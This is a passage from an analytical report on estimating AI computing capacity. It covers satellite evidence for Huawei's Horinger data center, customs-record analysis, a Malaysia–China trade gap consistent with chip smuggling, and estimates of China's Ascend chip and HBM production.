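No image shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei fills its racks with whatever it was selling four months earlier, which would be mostly the 910C. This is reasonable for Huawei's own data center, though the company might keep its newest chips for customers or for itself. Cottier and Bye's totals imply about 1,500 watts per chip. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that around 16,000 Ascend chips draw 23 MW, or about 1,440 watts each, so the power assumption at least looks sensible.

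The 90% interval for the Horinger site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and the interval runs from about 3% to 13% if the figure for Colossus 2 is exactly right.

Part of the difference comes from the chips' efficiency. Horinger has 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing power, because it needs about 2,100 watts for each H100e. Extra electricity can compensate for inefficient chips only if Huawei has enough chips to use it.

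The database also gives a cost of $6.4 billion for Horinger. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt, the same rate it uses for American sites, so the figure isn't evidence of what Huawei paid.

#### The next buildings at Horinger

The fourth building had not shown signs of running by November 2026. According to a local government notice, the builders finished its "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Epoch AI treats this as the end of construction and allows three more months to install the servers, which gives a starting date of December 22. The campus would then have about 104,000 H100e.

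A fifth AI building was under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028, based on how long similar buildings took at Horinger and at another Huawei campus, in Wuhu. It can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips. Applying the same 76% occupancy rate and assuming Huawei uses its newer Ascend 950DT chips, Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e for the whole campus. This forecast rests on much less evidence than the current estimate, because the chip model, the number of chips and the opening date are all assumptions.

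### What replaces permits in China

The notice about Horinger's fourth building is typical of the Chinese records that analysts use. China has no equivalent of the searchable American permit databases, so analysts piece together a site's history from several less detailed sources.

Chinese local governments announce ceremonies, approvals and finished projects, partly to advertise their success in attracting investment. These notices are useful for dates and locations. State-owned companies also publish tenders when they buy equipment. In 2024, for example, China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, sought almost 8,000 AI servers in one purchase. A tender can contain more detail about hardware than an American air permit, because it may list the type and number of servers. But the servers that arrive may differ from those requested, and they may go to many cities. Private companies such as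 ByteDance don't have to publish tenders.

State media are a good source of locations and regional totals. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times its level less than two years earlier. That would be about 14% of the national total for September and would account for some of the capacity missing from the Guizhou, Jiangsu and Beijing figures. Horinger's chips would provide roughly 80,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision. If the regional figure uses the same precision, Horinger's share would be 22%, which is plausible for one of the region's largest sites but doesn't confirm either number.

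Superlatives in the same articles are less reliable. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) repeats Envision's description of it as the world's largest AI computing facility of its kind. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gives a capacity of 2 gigawatts, but that is the planned total. Cottier and Bye searched China's main hubs for large AI sites, reviewed the top contenders, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab belonging to VNET, a Chinese data-center company.

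Some plans become public only through the press. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips equals about half an H100e, so the DeepSeek site would have nearly 80,000 H100e. Satellite images should eventually show whether DeepSeek builds the site, but not whether it gets all the chips.

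### Small and scattered sites

Satellite images work best for big, purpose-built campuses. A smaller data center may occupy part of an office block or an old factory, with its cooling equipment indoors or mixed in with a neighbor's. It also attracts less news coverage, so researchers may not know where to look.

China has many sites to check. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers and 60 intelligent computing centers there in 2023. Only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers were Chinese in Epoch AI's July 2026 data, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

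Three sites the size of Horinger would have about 243,000 H100e. China's official total for September 2026 converts to about 2.6 million H100e, more than ten times as much. Either most of China's AI compute is in smaller sites or the official figure is far too high, and images of the largest campuses can't show which. Small sites could plausibly hold a lot of compute, since a hundred 20 MW sites with Horinger's efficiency would have about 9,500 H100e each, or almost a million in total.

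Epoch AI has the same problem in the United States, where it says many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some large American sites are also hard to measure. For example, Amazon's standard data centers can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

### Idle data centers

Satellite images can help identify unused space. When Cottier and Bye surveyed the North zone at Horinger, they could see no cooling equipment on one of the finished buildings, and the equipment at the site had not changed for at least six months. Images are much less useful for telling a busy data center from a mostly idle one, since both may have fans turning.

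Idle capacity has been a serious problem in China. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that as much as 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. Many investors had rushed to build AI data centers without customers or experience, and some centers had chips or networks that suited few buyers. The 80% figure is now old and didn't come from a careful national measurement. The more recent 76% figure for Horinger is the share of racks occupied, so it doesn't show how heavily the chips in those racks are used.

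Data centers can sit idle despite the shortage that Tencent's president described, because an underused local center may have old chips or too few to train a large model. Empty racks are a separate problem, because a researcher who assumes that every finished building is full will overestimate China's compute stock.

### Why images cannot identify the chips

A satellite photograph of a finished building shows only the outside. Images taken during construction sometimes reveal where the rows of racks will go, which helps with estimates of capacity, but they don't show the servers, which are installed after the roof is on. Thermal satellites could help show whether a building is running. The Federation points to HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across. But heat can't reveal whether the chips inside are Nvidia's or Huawei's, because chips that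 use the same amount of electricity give off the same amount of heat.

Estimates of a site's computing power depend heavily on which chips it uses. The 170 MW at Horinger supports about 81,000 H100e with Huawei's chips, but would support about 200,000 with the hardware in Colossus 2. Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, but an independent Chinese data center could contain Huawei chips, legally imported H20s, smuggled Blackwells or a mixture. Analysts can narrow this down only with purchase records, company statements or accounts from people who have been inside.

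## What customs records show

TSMC makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, so buyers in the United States and China have to import them. Customs offices in the exporting and importing countries record these shipments. The records cover every importer, including companies that publish no accounts. But governments designed them to collect duties and measure trade, so they describe goods only in broad categories.

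### What a customs declaration contains

Suppose a factory in Taiwan sells a server containing eight Nvidia chips to a company in Malaysia. The seller files an export declaration in Taiwan and the buyer files an import declaration in Malaysia. Each declaration lists a product code, a value and the other country. Statistical agencies add up the declarations and usually publish monthly totals for each code and country, without company names.

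The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of goods. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add more digits for finer categories. Four codes matter most for AI hardware:

| Code | What it covers | AI hardware it can include |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Complete servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some AI chips on boards |
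| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | AI chips on boards, graphics cards |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare chips |

The Tom's Hardware article *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that Nvidia classifies its servers under customs code 8471.50 and its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. Other companies may use different codes.

The declared value is normally the invoice price. Most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but leave them out of exports, so the importing country's figure tends to be slightly higher.

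An importing country normally lists the country where the goods were made as its trading partner, while an exporting country lists the last destination it knows of. If a Singaporean trader buys a server made in Malaysia and resells it to a company in Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Singapore records a re-export, meaning that the goods left without significant processing. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in the transit country's trade figures.

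Declarations can also be false. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shippers had declared them as electric components and planned to send them on to another Asian country. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes a similar June seizure of 72 servers declared as "computer components". Customs valued the October servers at about $400,000 each and the June ones at about $180,000.

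### Why no code isolates AI chips

An AI server that costs $400,000 and an ordinary one that costs $5,000 can have the same six-digit customs code. Bare AI chips are even harder to find in the data, because their code, 8542.31, also covers the processors in phones, cars and washing machines. World imports under that code fell from $356 billion in 2022 to $304 billion in 2023 even though demand for AI chips was rising sharply, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*.

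Chips imported inside other goods aren't recorded as chip imports. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* puts recorded US chip imports in 2024 at only $40 billion. Imports under the three computer codes in the table came to about $128 billion that year, so an analyst who looked only at chips would have missed most of the AI hardware.

Some international databases also lack a separate entry for Taiwan, the most important exporter. World Trade Atlas points out that BACI, a widely used trade dataset, combines Taiwan with other places under the heading "Other Asia".

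Researchers can make the data more useful by combining the main computer codes and looking for growth above the level before the AI boom, or by using the longer national codes. Where a country publishes quantities, they can divide value by quantity to separate expensive servers from cheap ones. Records of individual shipments are better still, because they may name the company and the chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, took this approach with six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate how many chips have been diverted.

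### The scale of American imports

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* combines the three computer codes. Its monthly figures add up to US imports of $74 billion in 2023, $128 billion in 2024 and $130 billion in the first seven months of 2025. The American share of world imports under these codes rose from 24% in January 2022 to 49% in July 2025.

These totals include ordinary computers and parts. US imports averaged $6.8 billion a month in 2022, before most of the AI boom, and reached $24.3 billion in July 2025. If ordinary imports stayed flat, a reasonable first guess is that the whole increase, about $17.5 billion for that month, was AI hardware.

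That shortcut works badly for China, which makes and trades large amounts of ordinary electronics. Under the same codes, China and Hong Kong together imported $98 billion of goods in 2024, more than three-quarters of the American figure. In March 2025 they overtook the United States, with $18.7 billion. The $10 billion increase from February was more than twice what Nvidia earned from H20s that whole spring. Much of it must therefore have come from other goods or from goods that both Hong Kong and the mainland recorded.

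Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit American codes by whether the goods go into building or running AI infrastructure. By this measure, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025 and had grown 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown 3%. The Federal Reserve's narrower group more than tripled between the first seven months of 2023 and the same months of 2025, which suggests Waugh's category contains many goods whose sales have grown more slowly than server sales. Waugh's category is a better measure of what the AI boom adds to trade than of how many chips arrived.

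Waugh also found that Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of US trade in these products, and that Mexico matters for both exports and imports. If an American company sends chips to Mexico and gets them back inside servers, the chips count as US imports when the servers arrive, and they may already have been counted when they first came from Taiwan. To avoid counting them twice, an estimate of the number of chips in the US has to subtract exports.

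### Epoch AI's estimate of national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, created by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Melito and Juniewicz estimate that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving around 18% for everywhere else. Epoch AI released the explorer on October 27, 2026, and updated it on November 12.

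In outline, any estimate of this kind needs a calculation like this for each country:

compute added = (value of AI chip imports − value of re-exports) ÷ price per H100e + domestic production

The price per H100e varies widely between chips. A billion dollars buys about 87,000 H20s at $11,500 each, or 13,000 H100e. It buys about 83,000 of AMD's MI308Xs at $12,000 each, or 55,000 H100e. Applying one average price to every country would therefore overstate the computing power of China's H20 imports. Customs values also cover whole servers, so the calculation has to allow for the cost of memory, ordinary processors and networking.

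Customs records don't capture a Huawei chip made and installed in China because it never crosses a border, so analysts have to add domestic production separately. This matters much more for China's share than for the share of a country like Malaysia, which designs no leading AI chips. Some parts of Chinese chips are imported, and analysts have to avoid counting them once as imports and again as part of the finished chip.

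The 72% is a share by host country, close to IFP's estimate of roughly 75%. The Chinese figure is about twice the share in Epoch AI's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips.

Customs data can capture some smuggled chips if someone declares them on arrival. A server that enters Malaysia openly and leaves under a false description could stay in Malaysia's total permanently. Hong Kong publishes its own trade statistics, so China's share also depends on whether the analyst adds Hong Kong's imports, such as the H200s waiting there in November 2026.

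### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

In early 2025 Taiwan's exports of computer hardware to Malaysia rose so quickly that many people suspected smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives their value as $1.12 billion in January and $2.74 billion in April. The earlier Tom's Hardware article gives $1.87 billion for March. The three months total $5.7 billion.

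The timing looked suspicious because the United States had been tightening its controls on China. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. But in April the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim suggested two other explanations. Buyers might have been rushing to beat new US export controls due on May 15, or companies might have been processing the hardware in Malaysia before shipping it elsewhere.

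Malaysia was also building many data centers. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) puts the country's data-center capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts in mid-2025, with another 3 gigawatts under development. Investment in the centers since 2021 had passed $43 billion.

By a rough calculation, these sites could have powered the hardware. If all $5.7 billion was spent on eight-chip servers costing $180,000 to $400,000 each, it bought 114,000 to 253,000 chips. At 1,500 watts per chip, they would need 170 to 380 megawatts, at most 13% of the capacity under development.

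Construction is therefore enough to explain the surge in imports, and the Taiwanese figures alone were weak evidence of smuggling. They also can't rule it out, because Taiwan's records don't show where chips went after reaching Malaysia. Even chips that stayed in Malaysia may have served Chinese customers, as Megaspeed's did in Southeast Asia.

### Comparing both sides of a trade

Evidence of chips leaving Malaysia has to come from other records. Every legal shipment should appear in both the exporting country's figures and the importing country's. Economists call these paired figures mirror trade statistics, and a large gap between them can reveal false declarations.

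Two countries' customs records of the same trade often disagree, and many of the gaps have nothing to do with chips. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that in 2025 China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded arriving. Tariff evasion is one likely reason, since an American importer who understates the value of goods pays less duty.

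Trade between Taiwan and the United States is a useful test of how far honest records can differ. Adding up the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for 2024 gives these totals:

| Code | Taiwan's recorded exports to the US | US recorded imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
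| Total | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |

The two countries' figures for complete servers are almost identical. Their figures for the other two customs codes differ by $25 billion and $18 billion in opposite directions, evidently because the countries often classify the same hardware differently. Taiwan's total across all three codes is only about 15% higher.

Figures for the server code, 8471.50, can also be unreliable. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under this code, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports. The two countries' totals across all three codes still agreed to within 3% that month.

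### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Freight and insurance explain very little of the gap. If they added 10% to the value of Malaysia's recorded exports, the gap would shrink by only $60 million. A middleman's markup could explain more, but even if Chinese buyers paid double the value declared in Malaysia, $2.6 billion of the gap would remain.

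Shipping delays are an even weaker explanation. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the two years, so a full month's delay would typically shift about that much from one period to the next, and air freight takes only days. If trade was growing, delays would also make China's total too low, the opposite of what happened.

Misclassification could matter much more, given the mismatch between Taiwan's and the United States' customs figures. If Malaysian exporters listed servers as computer parts and Chinese importers listed them as servers, the server figures would disagree even though both countries had recorded every shipment. Including the parts codes in both countries' totals would test this, because a gap caused by honest coding differences should mostly disappear. But some wrong codes are deliberate, as the seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport show.

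Re-exports are the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. If Malaysian-made servers reached China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China would record them as Malaysian, but Malaysia would not record them as exports to China. For re-exports to explain the whole gap, Malaysia would need to have exported at least $3.2 billion of servers to such places, and those places' records should show servers going on to China. Such records wouldn't prove the trade was legal, because smugglers use middlemen in the same cities.

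Smugglers could have reasons to hide servers from Malaysian customs and then declare them in China. US export controls are not Chinese law, and a Chinese buyer may need proper import papers for tax purposes. An exporter in Malaysia has more to hide from the American authorities and their local partners.

For most of the period, exporters breaking US rules had less reason to lie to Malaysian customs. As of June 2025, according to The Diplomat, Malaysia did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods. It introduced a permit requirement later that year. Even before then, exporters had some reason to lie, because an accurate declaration would have left evidence.

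The gap is good evidence that Malaysia's recorded exports to China leave out a lot of server trade. The gap and the seizures together make smuggling through Malaysia a likely explanation for at least part of the missing trade. They don't prove that the servers contained banned chips, because Chinese companies could legally import H20s until April 2025 and ordinary servers throughout. But those legal goods should have appeared in both countries' records, so they don't explain the gap.

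If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled eight-chip servers, at $180,000 to $400,000 each, it would represent 64,000 to 142,000 chips. Counting each chip as one H100e gives 10 to 22% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. If the chips were Blackwells, their computing power would be about two and a half times as high. Smuggling through Malaysia alone could exceed the gap, because servers declared as something else in both countries would not appear in it.

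Monthly totals probably can't show how many AI servers have left Malaysia, but the country's government has better information. According to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026), customs will help review AI chip shipments. Investigators could find out how many servers have left by matching individual import declarations against the servers now in Malaysian data centers.

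## Estimating how many AI chips China makes

Customs records miss the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei makes most of these, but it has no listed shares and doesn't publish how many Ascends it produces. Analysts therefore count the parts it can get and work out how many finished chips they would make:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

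The packaging yield is the share of chips that work after the factory joins their parts. Each Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei needs four million stacks to use a million logic dies.

### Logic dies from SMIC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies in batches on silicon wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

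A 910C die measures about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a standard wafer. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than 50% of SMIC's dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. If the true figure is 40%, each wafer gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 two-die 910Cs. At that rate, 5,000 wafers a month, a ninth of SMIC's advanced capacity, would supply 960,000 910Cs a year before packaging losses.

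The yield could easily be worse than 40%, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect:

share of good dies = e<sup>−(defects per mm² × die area)</sup>

Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's chip production gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. With the same density of defects, the formula gives yields of 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950. A wafer would then provide about 14 good 910C dies or 50 good Ascend 950 dies, which is probably why Huawei made the newer dies smaller. Even at an 18% yield, those 960,000 910Cs would need only a quarter of SMIC's capacity. SMIC also serves phone makers and other chip designers, but it could apparently still make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use.

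Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to packaging the chip, compared with three months at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in June adds nothing to that year's total of finished chips.

### The dies that TSMC made

SMIC's capacity is a poor guide to Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025, because Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC. US export controls barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei, but TSMC nominally made them for Sophgo, another Chinese company. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC has since stopped shipping to Sophgo and says it followed the rules.

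In 2024, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had obtained relatively few dies this way. A year later, Patel and colleagues estimated the number at more than 2.9 million.

That could have covered Huawei's entire output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Making those chips would take at most 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. Patel and colleagues think SMIC supplied some of the dies. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none. One reason is that Huawei's plans show the Ascend 950 with less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if Huawei had plenty of good dies.

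Epoch AI notes that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Published totals usually count such chips as Chinese, which is fine for estimating how many chips China has but overstates how many it could have made without foreign parts.

### The memory stockpile

HBM has a similar history. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month, and that China built up 13 million from all sources. They calculate that this is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes eight stacks per chip and no packaging failures. With the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI uses, it would be enough for 1.3 million.

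Epoch AI tries to work out how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack held 16 gigabytes (GB) and that Huawei got 80% of them:

- **Memory obtained:** 13 million × 80% × 16 GB = 166.4 million GB
- **Memory used:** (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 121.6 million GB
- **Chips from the remainder:** 44.8 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = 280,000 910Cs

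The result is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, the rest would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

Epoch AI then adds another 150,000 chips because it assumes that smuggled HBM let Huawei save some of its stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI admits this is guesswork. It estimated the amount of smuggled HBM by taking the unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied the smugglers, and dividing them by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. This calculation would miss HBM smuggled in other ways. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes companies shipping partly assembled modules to China, where someone removes the HBM and puts it on a Chinese chip.

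### A worked example with Chinese memory

Once the foreign stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend much more on Chinese HBM, mainly from CXMT. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimated in February that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026. With eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield, the calculation is:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

AI Frontiers rounds this to 600,000. Rounding the input matters about as much, since 6.75 million stacks would give 590,000. The 7 million units must be finished stacks for the arithmetic to work, although the article calls them "dies". A stack contains at least eight memory dies, so 7 million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips.

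Eight stacks is right for the 910C, which has 128 GB of memory in 16 GB stacks. It isn't right for every Ascend. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend 950DTs to have four stacks of 24 GB each. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Finished chips |
|---|---|
| None | 612,500 |
| Packaging yield of 80% | 700,000 |
| Packaging yield of 50% | 437,500 |
| Four stacks per chip | 1,225,000 |
| 2 million stacks | 175,000 |

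The last row uses Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast of CXMT's 2026 output. Their forecast may well be closer to the truth. Epoch AI expects CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, to supply enough memory for 240,000 950DTs in 2026. At four stacks each and an 80% packaging yield, that takes 1.2 million stacks. The national total is roughly 1.5 million after adding the share Epoch AI assigns to other Chinese designers, which is less than a quarter of AI Frontiers' figure.

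Timing could explain most of that difference. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use about 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip, so only wafers that CXMT starts by July count towards 2026. Steady growth would put CXMT at only about 20,000 wafers a month by then. Allowing for gradual growth and the delay cuts Epoch AI's estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without these adjustments, its national total would be about 6 million stacks.

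CXMT's prospectus also points to a low number. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary memory brought in about 99% of CXMT's $8.6 billion revenue in 2025. If the other 1% all came from HBM at $15 per gigabyte, CXMT sold enough HBM for about 45,000 910Cs that year. It had little reason to make more HBM, because ordinary memory was more profitable and gave over three times as much capacity per wafer. Wang and colleagues also estimate that only about 25% of the HBM CXMT produces is usable.

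*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 25 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. But Huawei is shipping what it calls its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer.

### Comparing the estimates

Outsiders' figures for Chinese production differ widely, even for 2025:

| Source | Published | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Scope or main assumption |
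|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | | All Chinese AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Huawei; only CXMT's HBM in 2026 |
| McGuire, main case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million | Huawei; continued growth |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million | Huawei; double the main case |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | | 600,000 | All designers; only Chinese HBM |
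| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Huawei; foreign HBM and chips without HBM included |

McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000, which looks like a mix-up with its forecast for 2026.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips is harder to reconcile with the rest. It might make sense if it counts only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, though McGuire's summary doesn't describe it that way. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low, and the memory stockpile supports their view.

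The 2025 estimates from Epoch AI and from Patel and colleagues agree, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes several inputs from SemiAnalysis, including CXMT's wafer numbers, so one mistake could affect both.

For 2026, the disagreement is mostly about memory. Epoch AI divides its 1.5 million Ascends as follows:

- 750,000 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM
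- 430,000 910Cs with HBM from the stockpile
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM nearly match the forecast by Patel and colleagues, but they had not expected the 950PR. They considered ordinary memory unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is designed to process users' prompts, a task that needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth.

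Huawei's reported plans are a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI notes a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* relays an older Bloomberg report of a plan for 600,000 910Cs, well above Epoch AI's figure of 430,000. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* adds that the plan allowed for up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Production can fall short of plans. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so even a short delay would push much of that chip's production into 2027.

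Prices support the idea that memory is the bottleneck. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Huawei's 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan in September and its 950PR more than 80,000. The two chips have the same logic dies, so most of the price difference presumably reflects the memory. Huawei had raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20 to 50% in two months, and HBM on China's grey market cost several times as much as it did elsewhere.

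#### Huawei's share of world computing power

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. At the top of Epoch AI's range, the share is 6%. Huawei's output grows more slowly in H100e than in number of chips, because each Ascend 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.77.

The conversion will change again soon, since Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But better chips won't remove the memory limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output, if it uses only Chinese HBM.

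### Other Chinese designers

Chip output is easier to estimate for several of Huawei's smaller rivals. Cambricon and Hygon publish accounts as listed companies. Others have issued prospectuses, which can include unit sales, so analysts don't have to guess a chip price to estimate them from revenue. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and Baidu's, Kunlunxin, are harder to assess because they also supply their parent companies, so outside sales may not cover everything they make.

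ChinaTalk combined Epoch AI's data on Huawei with figures for these companies in spring 2026:

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
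| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |
| Total | about 2,445,000 | about 904,000 | 0.37 |

Huawei made about half of the chips but accounts for 77% of the computing power, so an error in its numbers would affect the total far more than an error in any other row. ChinaTalk left out a few small designers, such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, because their chips have no public specifications. Even 20,000 chips from these designers, at 0.2 H100e each, would add only 4,000 H100e.

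A designer's best-known chip may not be the one it sells. Biren's BR100 had a higher 16-bit rating than the H100, according to Blablová and Rahman, but export restrictions stopped TSMC from making it in quantity. ChinaTalk's figure for Biren works out to less than a fifth of an H100 per chip.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e for the total. The interval is wide mainly because converting each chip to H100e is uncertain, especially for Huawei's chips. The total is also out of date. ChinaTalk's count for Iluvatar stops in June 2025, but TrendForce reports that the company's shipments to ByteDance alone have reached 100,000 chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, almost three times its total in the table, although it would need enough HBM and more of SMIC's capacity. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Huawei will add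 nearly as much computing power in that year as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese designers combined.

### Rated and delivered performance

DeepSeek's tests suggest that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance, instead of the 77% that its rating implies.

Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's *rated* 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. That would be 593 trillion, or 79% of the 910C's rating of 752 trillion. But H100s reached only 700 to 750 trillion in SemiAnalysis's tests, or 71% to 76% of their rating, so on this reading the 910C would get closer to its rating than the H100 does. That seems unlikely, given the state of Huawei's software. If DeepSeek compared *measured* speeds, the 910C reached about 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of its rating.

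Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e would lower ChinaTalk's total from 904,000 to about 795,000. Applying the same discount to every Chinese chip would lower the total to about 707,000, still well inside ChinaTalk's range.

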